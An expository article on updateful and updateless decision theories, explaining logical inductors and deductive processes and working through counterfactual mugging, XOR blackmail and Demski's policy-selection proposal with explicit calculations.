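# Updateful and updateless decision theories, and observations in the deductive state

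## Choosing actions, choosing policies, and what a logical inductor knows

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, averages the numbers for each option, weighted by probability, and takes the option with the highest average. This rule doesn't specify what counts as an option or which probabilities to use, and both matter when the agent learns something before it acts. An *updateful* agent revises its beliefs based on what it has observed and then picks an action. An *updateless* agent chooses a complete plan for every observation it might make, using beliefs that leave out the actual observation, and then carries out the part of the plan that applies.

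For most decisions people face, both procedures lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour mainly when somebody in the environment can predict the agent, or reacts to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Much of the work on such cases comes from researchers at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, and from the discussion forum LessWrong. Since 2016 they have had a mathematical model, the *logical inductor*, of a reasoner that is unsure even about mathematics. In that model, updating on an observation means adding a sentence that reports it to the set of sentences the reasoner treats as established. Whoever sets up the problem has to decide whether to add that sentence, and at what stage.

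### The two rules, and when they agree

Write o for an observation, a for an action, U for utility and E for expectation under the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before o came in. A vertical bar reads "given", and "argmax over a" picks out the action for which the expression after it is largest. The updateful rule is

a* = argmax over a of E[U | o, a].

A *policy*, written σ, is a function from possible observations to actions. (Machine learning usually writes π for a policy. Here π is the number, whose distant digits are the field's stock example of a fact nobody has computed.) The updateless rule is

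σ* = argmax over σ of E[U | σ], followed by the action σ*(o).

An updateless agent uses its observation o at the last step, when it looks up what σ* prescribes for o. It does not compare the policies again with o taken as given.

Someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. The forecast is for rain on 40% of mornings, and it then rains 75% of the time. On the other 60% the forecast is dry, and it rains 10% of the time. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of −1 whatever the weather, getting wet has −5, and staying dry without the umbrella has 0. After a rain forecast, an updateful agent compares −1 for carrying the umbrella with 0.75 × −5 = −3.75 for leaving it, and carries it. After a dry forecast, it compares −1 with −0.5 and leaves the umbrella at home. An updateless agent compares four policies before seeing any forecast. Carrying the umbrella only after a rain forecast averages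 −0.7, always carrying it −1, never carrying it −1.8, and carrying it only after a dry forecast −2.1. The updateless agent picks the −0.7 policy, so it acts the same way as the updateful agent.

The agreement is no accident of the numbers. The value of any policy is a sum over the observations it might meet:

E[U | σ] = Σ over o of P(o | σ) × E[U | o, σ].

Suppose the chance of each observation does not depend on the policy, so that P(o | σ) is just P(o). Suppose also that what happens after o depends only on the action taken after o, so that the rest of the policy drops out. Then

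E[U | σ] = Σ over o of P(o) × E[U | o, σ(o)],

and each term contains exactly one of the policy's choices. Nothing the agent plans for a dry forecast can raise or lower the term for a rain forecast. The way to maximise the sum is to maximise each term separately, and maximising the term for o is the updateful rule. (The updateless rule puts no constraint on what σ does after an observation of probability zero, since that term is worth nothing either way.)

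Both suppositions can fail. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game in which the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after the other. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and his payoffs make it best for him to answer honestly. Alice loses p² dollars. She plays only once, and Bob cannot see her face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

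If Alice draws Low and reasons from there, she should show the card, because p then falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show only Low cards, Bob infers that a hidden card is High, and she loses the full dollar whenever she holds a High one. Her average loss is 50 cents. It is also 50 cents if she shows only High cards or shows both. If she never shows her card, Bob can't tell which one she holds, so he says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Always hiding is therefore the best policy, even though it costs Alice 25 cents when she holds a Low card that she could have shown for free. The terms of the sum can't be optimized separately here, because the cost of hiding a Low card depends on whether she would also have hidden a High one.

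*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a blackmail case that violates the other supposition, that the observation is equally likely whatever the policy. A researcher who can perfectly predict a stock-trading program has written a virus that will cost the program at least $150 million unless it wires him $100 million within a day. He releases the virus only if he is quite sure the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying loses less than refusing, so an updateful agent pays. An agent comparing policies sees that a policy of refusing makes the observation "the virus is out" almost impossible, so it expects to lose almost nothing by refusing. Refusing would still lose more than paying if the virus did somehow get out, but the updateless calculation gives that case very little weight because it is so unlikely under that policy.

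Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories* distinguishes updateless from updateful agents by which problems are fair tests of them. An updateless agent can expect to do well on problems where its payoff depends on its behaviour under any input it might have received. For an updateful agent, even a sophisticated one, the fair problems are those where the payoff depends only on its behaviour given the input it actually received.

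### Where the updateless rule came from

The idea dates from 2009, and Arbital credits it jointly to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, both writing on LessWrong. Nesov contributed a puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), in which the money an agent receives after one result of a coin toss depends on what it would have done after the other result. Alice's game works in much the same way, and Demski and Garrabrant call the two problems equivalent. Dai supplied a procedure a few months later.

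Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm S of an artificial agent. S receives a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai models the world as a program that calls S as a subroutine, and the agent is unsure which program it is. The agent works out how each candidate program would run if S returned Y on input X, and returns the output with the best expected result. It never sets the probability of any program to zero because of X. As in the earlier separating sum, a program that never calls S with X, and does not otherwise depend on what S returns for X, contributes the same amount for every Y, so the agent can leave it out of the comparison.

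Dai checks that his rule reproduces ordinary learning in a case where ordinary learning is right. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red and receives a logarithmic score for accuracy. The algorithm does no Bayesian updating, but the outputs that maximise the average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out are the same probabilities that updating would give: 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on.

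In this first version S chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai revised it in February 2010 so that the agent optimises its whole strategy at once, and the later form is the one that matches the definition of updateless choice above. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it out. For every input-output mapping f the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ over E of M(f, E) × U(E),

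where E here ranges over possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to history E if it implements f. It finds the mapping f* with the highest value before using any input, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). McAllister's f is σ under another letter.

The better-known theories in philosophy are updateful as usually stated. *Evidential* decision theory scores an action by expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it, which is the literal reading of the formula E[U | o, a]. *Causal* decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* summarises it, lets the probabilities of outcomes depend on an option only through what the option causes. Soares and Fallenstein describe a common way to formalise this, which is to draw the situation as a causal graph, cut the links into the agent's action, set the action by hand, and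 work out the effects downstream. The two theories disagree about what an action can count as evidence of, but both evaluate actions with the beliefs the agent has when it chooses, including what it has observed. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* therefore lists both as refusing to pay in Nesov's puzzle, while the updateless theory pays.

The causal-evidential dispute is therefore separate from the question of whether a theory is updateful or updateless. An updateless theory could either condition on a policy or intervene on it. The formula E[U | σ] follows the evidential style, mostly because the logical-inductor literature does.

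### Uncertainty about what one could work out

To work out what a program would do if S returned Y, an agent using Dai's algorithm has to know the results of computations it may not have time to run. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would somehow supply probabilities for these results, and he called the handling of such uncertainty an open problem.

Standard probability theory does not fill the gap. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes someone who knows a computer's program but not its output. If the output depends on a coin toss the person did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the person has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not computed.

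An ideal Bayesian cannot have this kind of uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since a true statement of this kind follows from arithmetic alone. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So the ideal Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before computing anything. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) similarly object that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent that can perform every relevant computation.

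Without the assumption, finishing a calculation changes what the agent believes, much as an observation does, so the choice between updateful and updateless arises for calculations too. *Logical updatelessness* means choosing a policy as if the results of one's own computations were not yet known. Demski and Garrabrant list it as an open problem because Dai's theory is thoroughly Bayesian and logical uncertainty is not. They add that the updateless rule only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, which a reasoner that has yet to think of some possibilities cannot do.

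### Prices, traders and the sets D_n

Garrabrant and colleagues answered part of this with a model of belief based on a market. Every sentence φ of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, and that price is its probability for the sentence. The sequence of daily prices is written (P_1, P_2, ...), so P_n(φ) = 0.75 means that on day n the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75%.

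It also receives a slow supply of settled facts. A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each contained in the next:

D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 ⊆ ...

In the standard example, D_n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner is meant to give theorems high prices long before they appear in D_n.

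The prices are reasonable because no trader can exploit them. A *trader* is a strategy that places buy and sell orders each day based on the prices so far. The orders have to vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no workable price, because traders would buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above. With continuity, there is always a price at which they do neither. Decision problems need this continuity because the market includes sentences about the agent's own action.

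D_n determines what a trader's holdings could be worth on day n, before every share has paid out. An assignment of true or false to every sentence is allowed if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and marks everything in D_n true. Each allowed assignment gives the holdings a value, and the model treats all these values as possible on day n. A trader *exploits* the market if the set of these values, over all days, is bounded below but not above, which means the trader can make unlimited gains while never risking more than a fixed sum. A market is a *logical inductor* over a given deductive process if no trader that can compute its orders in time polynomial in n exploits it.

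Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the sentence enters the deductive process, some live assignment marks it false, and on that assignment the trader has lost everything it spent. If the sentence enters on day t, every live assignment marks it true from then on, each share is worth a dollar, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. Since the trader never risked losing more than about 50 cents times t, this market is not a logical inductor.

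In the paper's second example, a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Neither φ nor ψ can be proved, but "φ or ψ" can. Once that disjunction is in D_n, every live assignment makes at least one of the two true, so the holdings are worth at least $10. A sentence in D_n therefore affects much more than its own price, because it rules out every assignment that conflicts with it and the sentences already there, taken together.

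Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Its prices become fully consistent in the limit, and if distant digits of π are hard to predict, it eventually assigns about 10% probability to "the nth digit is a 7". These are long-run guarantees, and the authors acknowledge that their bounds on how quickly they take hold are poor. Changing the prices on any finite number of days still leaves a logical inductor, so the definition does not force P_n(φ) to equal 1 on the day φ enters D_n. The reasoner's beliefs can take time to catch up with what it has been given, which is recorded in D_n.

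### The deductive state

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski, one of the researchers who applied logical inductors to decision problems, speaks informally of such a reasoner's *deductive state*. He does not define the phrase, but his usage closely fits the 2016 model, where the deductive state at stage n corresponds to D_n, the output of the deductive process up to that stage.

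He puts things into the deductive state that are not mathematical theorems, including a letter the agent has received, sense data, and axioms about the agent itself. The formal definition permits this because it requires only a computable, growing sequence of finite sets of sentences, and adding a few reports of observations leaves the sequence computable. The move is also natural because Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning a logical inductor's probabilities on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor over the deductive process with ψ added. Updating on an observation and writing it into the deductive state thus lead to the same kind of reasoner.

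Each D_n contains every sentence from the earlier stages, so an agent that wants to choose without some piece of information has to use a stage from before it arrived, or someone has to keep that information out of the deductive process altogether. The simplest decision rule, *logical inductor decision theory* (LIDT), does neither. With any observation already in D_n, it takes the action with the highest expected utility according to P_n, conditional on taking that action. Demski's alternative, *policy selection*, uses an earlier stage P_f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n, to choose a policy σ, which can then consult P_n to pick the action. The post *Universal Inductors* states the larger goal behind such proposals, which is to develop a logically updateless version of Dai's theory, with logical induction as a new approach to the problem.

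## Counterfactual mugging with an observed coin

Nesov's puzzle has the same structure as Alice's card game, but with only one choice. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and reliably predicts what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

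*Counterfactual Mugging* rules out two easy justifications for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it gains nothing from a reputation for paying. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so someone who believes in the many worlds of quantum mechanics can't justify paying by appealing to copies of themselves who collect the $10,000. The coin lands tails in nearly all of those worlds too.

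A policy here only has to settle what to do after tails, since after heads the agent has nothing to decide. Its value is

E[U | σ] = ½ × E[U | heads, σ] + ½ × E[U | tails, σ].

The expected value of paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while that of refusing is $0. As in Alice's game, the two terms can't be maximised separately, because the heads term depends on what the agent would do after tails. An agent that updates on tails maximises only the tails term.

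### LIDT with "tails" in the deductive state

In symbols, LIDT takes the action

a* = argmax over a of E_n[U | A = a],

where A is the agent's action and E_n is expectation according to the prices P_n. A logical inductor only prices sentences, so Garrabrant and colleagues build expectations out of prices. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, they add up the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n", and divide by n. (Dollar amounts need rescaling to fit between 0 and 1.) To get the expectation conditional on an action, one uses conditional prices instead, where P_n(φ | A = a) is the price of "φ and A = a" divided by the price of "A = a".

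Now suppose the deductive process has delivered "the coin fell tails" by stage n. If the market kept pricing heads at 30 cents, a trader could exploit it by selling a share every day, so a logical inductor's price for heads must fall towards 0.

Call that price h. If the agent trusts Omega's predictions, its two expected utilities are

pay: 10,000h − 100(1 − h)
refuse: 0.

At h = ½, paying is worth $4,950, as before. As h goes to 0, so does the prize's contribution to the expected value, leaving the agent to compare −$100 with $0, and it refuses to pay. At h = 0, raising the prize to a billion dollars would not change the agent's answer.

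The refusal might be just another case of LIDT's general weakness with actions it doesn't take. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant shows that, with some logical inductors, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 keeps taking the $5. One rich trader bets that if the agent takes the $10, the result will be bad. These bets lapse whenever the agent takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can place them again in the next round. The usual fix is *epsilon-exploration*, which makes the agent take every action with some small probability ε, so that bets about neglected actions are sometimes settled.

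Exploration doesn't lead the agent to pay in the mugging. Over a long series of independent muggings, the agent pays $100 only in rounds where the coin landed tails and receives $10,000 only in rounds where it landed heads. Whenever it tries paying, it loses $100 and gets nothing back in that round. Its beliefs about what paying leads to after tails are correct, and based on them it concludes that it should refuse.

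### Three places to put the observation

The agent can use what it saw by writing the sentence into D_n. It could also leave the sentence out of D_n and condition on it when comparing actions, by maximising E_n[U | tails, A = a]. Or it could leave the sentence out, choose the policy σ that maximises E_n[U | σ], and only then give that policy "tails" as its input.

| What happens to "the coin fell tails" | What the agent maximises over | Probability of heads in the comparison | Pay | Refuse | Choice |
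|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes into D_n | actions | near 0 | −$100 | $0 | refuse |
| It stays out of D_n, and the agent conditions on it | actions | near 0 | −$100 | $0 | refuse |
| It stays out of D_n and becomes the policy's input | policies | ½ | $4,950 | $0 | pay |

In the middle row, the market's price for heads stays at ½ because the deductive state doesn't include how the coin fell. The agent instead uses P_n(heads | tails), which is the price of "heads and tails" divided by the price of "tails", or roughly 0 divided by ½. This agent is following the evidential rule, so keeping an observation out of the deductive state is not enough to make an agent updateless.

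The updateless agent in the last row still observes the coin. This hardly matters in Nesov's game, since there is nothing to do after heads, but it matters in a version by Garrabrant. The agent again takes 5 or 10, and each round has a fresh random bit b, which the agent's deductive process delivers before the agent acts. A predictor, modelled as a second and much more powerful logical inductor, receives b only much later and until then assigns b = 1 a probability of ½. The agent receives a large bonus if b = 1 and the predictor expects it to take the 5 when b = 0.

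If the agent's deductive state contains b = 0, the agent knows there will be no bonus, so it prefers 10 to 5. If the state contains b = 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done under b = 0, so it again prefers 10. Garrabrant concludes that the agent will almost always take the 10 and miss the bonus.

Suppose the bonus is 100. The best policy is to take the 5 when b = 0 and the 10 when b = 1, which averages (5 + 110)/2 = 57.5. An agent that never looks at b can average 55 by always taking the 5, only 2.5 less than the best policy. An agent that learns b first and then reasons from there always takes the 10 and averages 10, which is 47.5 less than the best.

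Garrabrant argues that situations like this come up all the time, though he admits that the problem may seem contrived. For example, people with nothing to hide sometimes decline to answer a question, despite the awkwardness, so that their silence gives nothing away when they do have a secret. He adds that the same idea is central to poker.

His remedy for a Bayesian agent, shown in the last row of the table, is to go back to the prior and choose a policy from there. A logical inductor has no such prior, so the designer has to keep the coin's result out of D_n or, as in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, use an earlier stage of the market.

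### Adding an axiom and conditioning on it

The first two rows of the table give the same answer, but in earlier theories of logical uncertainty they didn't always amount to the same kind of learning.

Those theories defined a probability distribution P_T over the completions of a set of axioms T, where a completion settles every sentence that T leaves open. After learning a new sentence, one could add it to T and rebuild the distribution, or keep the old distribution and condition on the sentence. In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, Abram Demski describes work with Garrabrant on the mismatch between these two updates, which was still unsolved as far as he knew. A related post, *The Two-Update Problem*, states that P_T(φ) need not equal P_∅(φ | T), where P_∅ is the distribution built from no axioms.

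A toy prior over two sentences, A and B, shows how this can happen. It is defined by drawing repeatedly at random from the list A, not-A, B, not-B, and keeping each draw that is consistent with those already kept, until both sentences are settled. With no axioms, each of the four combinations of truth values has probability ¼. Conditioning on "A or B" removes the combination where both are false and leaves the other three equally likely, so A then has probability 2/3.

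Suppose the reasoner instead starts over with "A or B" as an axiom. Half the time the first draw is not-A or not-B, and the axiom then forces the remaining sentence to be true. This makes the combinations in which exactly one sentence is true more likely. Each of those has probability 3/8 and "A and B" has probability 1/4, so A has probability 5/8, or 62.5%. Conditioning on "A or B" gives A a probability of 66.7%, even though the reasoner learns the same sentence in both cases.

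The post with the formula also discusses a weaker requirement called *monotonicity*: adding a consequence of φ to the axioms should never make φ less probable. The toy prior barely passes in this instance. "A or B" follows from "A and B", and making it an axiom leaves the probability of "A and B" at ¼, whereas conditioning would have raised it to 1/3. One of the serious proposals, the "Worst Case Bayes" prior, was abandoned because it failed this requirement, according to the post.

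Demski also found the mismatch where nobody adds axioms. A program that approximates one of these distributions keeps finding proofs and has to work them into its probabilities. According to *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, every prior he and Garrabrant considered seemed to have such a step, and the step never looked like a Bayesian update. He connects this with Paul Christiano's "paradox of ignorance", in which an agent that starts with less mathematical knowledge might learn a general law faster. It can check many small cases quickly and count each one as evidence, while an agent that already knows the small cases has to wait for large ones to finish computing.

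One possible solution is to start with a prior that contains no logical information and condition it on logic, leaving only one kind of update. In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2*, Demski discusses Benja Fallenstein's proposal to mix together every *approximable* distribution, that is, every distribution that some program can converge to through successive guesses. Conditioning this mixture on logic is straightforward, but the mixture is not itself approximable.

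Logical inductors do much better here. Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence provably yields another logical inductor, and the same holds for a growing list of sentences, with the prices on day n conditioned on the first n sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one can therefore get a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic by conditioning one that starts with no axioms on the axioms of arithmetic.

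That is still weaker than the equation that failed for the earlier priors. The theorem puts the conditioned market in the same class as a market given the sentence as an axiom, but it doesn't make their prices equal. A theory can have many logical inductors, and they may settle on different probabilities for sentences the theory leaves open. An agent that conditioned on "tails" and an agent that had it in D_n might therefore disagree forever about some unrelated matter, but they can't disagree in the long run about heads, because the enlarged theory refutes it. The toy prior also gives heads a probability of exactly 0, whether the agent conditions on "tails" or has it in D_n. So even where the two-update problem remains, it gives an updateful agent no reason to pay Omega.

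### Slow prices and endless coins

The calculation of −$100 against $0 assumed that h had reached 0, but on any given day it may not have, since the price of an established sentence only has to approach 1. The agent prefers to pay whenever 10,000h is greater than 100(1 − h), which means whenever h is above 1/101 (just under 1%). An LIDT agent whose market still prices heads at 2 cents would value paying at $200 − $98 = $102, and so would pay. It would do so because it still gives some credence to having won, which is a bad reason to pay. With a prize of a billion dollars, the price of heads would have to fall below about one in ten million before the agent refused.

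Conditioning has similar early problems. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that hasn't yet learned how "and" works and prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents on a day when it prices ψ at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second would give "φ and ψ" a probability of 1,200% given ψ, so they cap conditional probabilities at 1.

For a single coin, the price of the actual result only has to rise above 100/101 eventually. If the agent faces a new coin every day, its market has to price each day's result correctly on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something close to this, which they call *provability induction*. If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, ..., then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, however hard the individual theorems are to prove. Let φ_n be the report of the nth toss as it appears in D_n. If a fast program can look up that report, then from some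 day on the market will price the actual result above 100/101 and the LIDT agent will refuse.

A deductive process cannot look up how a coin fell, because it has to be computable, which means that one program must output D_n for every n. The program can contain the result of a single toss, as the sentence "the coin fell tails", but almost surely no program outputs the results of an endless series of random tosses. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude randomly chosen axioms for this reason. They mention that one could build a logical inductor with a source of randomness by adding one random bit to the market each day, but they don't cover this in their paper.

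Garrabrant's version of the mugging needs an endless supply of random bits, which he gets from an *oracle*, a black box that a program can query for answers it could not compute. He gives access to the program that produces the deductive process and also to the traders, who need it because a trader that cannot read the reports can't profit from prices that ignore them. He says that modifying the definition this way "is not a problem", which is probably a safe assumption, though he doesn't redo the proofs. An agent with a camera needs the modified definition, because the 2016 theorems cover only deductive processes that a program can generate on its own.

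### Whether to pay

The argument for refusing is that the coin has landed, nothing else depends on what the agent does now, and the agent would rather keep the $100. LessWrong's entry on the problem reports Nesov's remark that the forum's slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could be taken as advice to refuse, because people who pay after tails end up poorer. One commenter on Nesov's post objected that the calculation that gives $4,950 assumes an even chance of winning, which the agent no longer has when Omega asks for the money.

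Nesov answers that someone who knew about the game before the toss could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they ever refused Omega. After tails, even an updateful agent with that contract would pay, since losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Signing is worth $4,950 on average, so an LIDT agent that knew about the game in advance would pay any amount under $4,950 to bind itself this way. Once it had seen tails, it would pay any amount under $100 to be released from the contract. Garrabrant calls this a failure of *reflective stability* because the agent would prefer to modify itself to use a different decision theory. He considers that a bad sign for the theory it has.

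This is a good argument for committing in advance, but Nesov designed the game so that the agent can't. Someone who first hears of it after tails can agree that a contract would have been a good idea and point out that they never signed one. Another commenter supplied the missing step, which is that if you want to be the sort of person who pays after tails, you have to pay when tails comes up. Omega predicts what the agent will decide, with or without a contract, so if the agent would talk itself out of paying at the last moment, Omega predicts that it will refuse. Demski and Garrabrant describe the updateless theory in much the same terms, as doing whatever the agent's earlier self would have committed to.

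Whether that step works depends on what we think a decision theory is for. A theory meant to give good results on average across the situations an agent might face should recommend paying, while one meant to pick the option with the best consequences given everything the agent now knows should recommend keeping the money. Both sides agree on the arithmetic, so more calculation won't settle the dispute. The stability argument counts against updateful theories for agents that can foresee such games and rewrite themselves, but it is weaker for an agent that had no warning.

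The LessWrong wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of the environment and often asked such questions. But if Omega keeps coming back, paying now can improve later outcomes, and the entry suggests that causal decision theory would then recommend paying too.

A commenter offered a more everyday case. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, and it loses. Some readers felt they owed Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that people pay Bob back to keep a friend, and that Bob would presumably have given them a winning ticket whether or not they would have repaid him for a losing one.

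A symmetrical version is harder to dismiss. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the opposite result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 and one that never pays gains nothing, whichever way the coin lands. The case still doesn't cleanly separate updateful agents from updateless ones, because after heads, an LIDT agent might take its own paying as strong evidence that it would have paid after tails, and pay for that reason.

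The objection that gives the updateless side most trouble accepts that one should choose policies and then asks about the prior. A commenter invented No-mega, who is as honest as Omega and gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* Omega's request. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 33%. (A commenter who used stakes of 10 and 1 got 9/29, or about 31%.)

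Having met Omega doesn't let an updateless agent ignore No-mega. The meeting is an observation, and the agent can't use it when comparing policies. No-mega pays according to what the policy prescribes for Omega's request, so it still affects the policy's expected value. Other commenters answered that No-mega is far less likely than Omega a priori, or that a third being with the opposite habits is just as likely as No-mega and cancels it out. Either answer would work, but both are claims about the prior. To get $4,950, the agent needs a prior that already gives Omega substantial probability and still gives heads a probability of ½. In a logical inductor, that means adding "Omega exists and plays this game" to the deductive state before the agent chooses its policy, and adding "the coin fell tails" only afterwards.

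## XOR blackmail: a letter the agent must be able to read

In the mugging, the agent did well if it chose its policy before "the coin fell tails" reached its deductive state. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could commit in advance to ignoring the coin. Demski replied that this is fine as a special case, but that information doesn't divide neatly into things to ignore and things to update on. The general question is how the agent wants its action to depend on the information.

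An agent can't decide whether to pay in response to a letter demanding money unless it knows that the letter came. Demski therefore includes the letter in the deductive state of P_n, the later of the two market stages that policy selection uses.

### Termites and an honest predictor

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and works out what she would do if she received a certain letter. In the letter, the predictor asks for $1,000 and explains that it sends the letter only if exactly one of two statements is true: she has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter.

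The problem is called *XOR blackmail* because logicians call "exactly one of the two" *exclusive or* (XOR). This version comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The LessWrong wiki's entry *termite dilemma* records Yudkowsky's objection that this isn't blackmail in the usual sense. The predictor didn't bring the termites and doesn't threaten to do anything.

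Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor never errs.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

The house has termites 1% of the time under either policy. The homeowner's policy affects only when she gets the letter, and the paying policy costs her an extra $1,000 in 99% of cases, or $990 on average.

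The stakes were higher in the original version, which Soares and Fallenstein called "Evidential Blackmail". A stock-trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks for $100 million on the same terms. On average, a program that pays loses $100.2 million, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

### Paying for good news

Suppose the letter has arrived and the homeowner follows evidential decision theory. She conditions on the letter and on each action, knowing that exactly one of the two statements is true. If she pays, she must have no termites, so she loses $1,000. If she refuses, she must have termites, so she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, and she would pay any demand below $1,000,000.

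The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose he guesses her response correctly 90% of the time, whichever response it is. Given the letter, the chance of termites is then about 0.11% if she pays and 8.3% if she refuses. She expects to lose roughly $2,100 by paying and $83,000 by refusing. She would pay a $1,000 demand even if the predictor were right only a little more than 51% of the time.

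The *tickle defence* is evidential theorists' standard reply to cases where an action seems to be good news but doesn't cause anything good. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own inclinations already has the evidence that her action would give her about its hidden causes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence doesn't help here, because the letter and the action together settle whether there are termites, however well she knows herself. She pays even if she already knows that she is going to pay. She could be stopped only by lowering her probability of paying to exactly zero, so that she could no longer condition on it. Someone else would then have had to find the right answer and convince her of it beforehand, which counts against evidential theory as a theory of choice.

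An updateful agent that follows causal decision theory refuses to pay. Let p be the probability it assigns to having termites after reading the letter. Paying can't remove termites that are already there, so the agent expects to lose $(1,000,000p + 1,000) if it pays and $1,000,000p if it refuses, which makes refusing $1,000 better for every p.

If this agent was 99% sure beforehand that it would refuse, the letter still raises its probability of termites from 1% to 50%, because the two ways it could have received the letter (termites and refusal, or no termites and payment) were equally likely. It updates fully on the letter and still makes the right choice. So an agent that compares actions makes the mistake only if it both updates on the letter and treats its own action as evidence about the termites.

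An agent that follows *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares advocate, also refuses. It considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, including any effects on people who predict that procedure. If it has termites, it concludes afterwards that the letter would never have come if it had paid. A causal agent concludes that it would still have received the letter, still had termites, and lost another $1,000. That would mean the predictor had made a mistake, which the problem rules out.

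### Policy selection, step by step

With the letter already in D_n, LIDT reasons like the evidential homeowner. Policy selection also conditions, but it uses the same logical inductor at two stages. To act on problem n, the agent does the following.

1. It runs the inductor to an early stage m = f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log n.
2. It takes a finite list of policies, uses the prices P_m to estimate the expected utility of adopting each one, and picks the highest.
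3. It runs the inductor on to stage n and gives the prices P_n to the chosen policy, which returns an action.

Each policy here is a program whose input is the whole market state P_n. A policy can depend on the letter through the price of "the letter came", so one candidate is "pay if that price is above 90 cents". LIDT's own rule is another candidate, since a program can carry it out by comparing a few expected values in P_n. Choosing that program does no harm in an ordinary problem like the umbrella, but in XOR blackmail it is in effect a policy of paying, and the early stage should rank it below refusing.

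Written out, with L_n for the list of policies, the second and third steps are

σ_n = argmax over σ in L_n of E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and problem x gets policy σ]
A(n) = σ_n(P_n).

Demski uses an unspecified problem x because traders at stage m may not yet be trading the long sentences that mention n. The market estimates the utility of x given only that f(x) = m. If f is the logarithm to base 2, rounded down, problem 1,000,000 goes to stage 19, along with every other problem from 524,288 to 1,048,575. Not knowing which of these it faces should do the agent little harm, because the chosen policy can look up sentences about the actual n in P_n. Demski also assumes a stronger inductor than usual, one that even traders with exponential running time can't exploit, so that P_m is already reliable about sentences that mention m.

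The list L_n has to grow, or the best policy might never get onto it. But if it grows too quickly, the estimates for most of the policies on it will be poor at any given time, and the policy with the highest estimate will tend to be one that the market has overrated. If a thousand policies are each worth 10, and the estimates are off by up to 5 either way, the highest estimate will probably be nearly 15.

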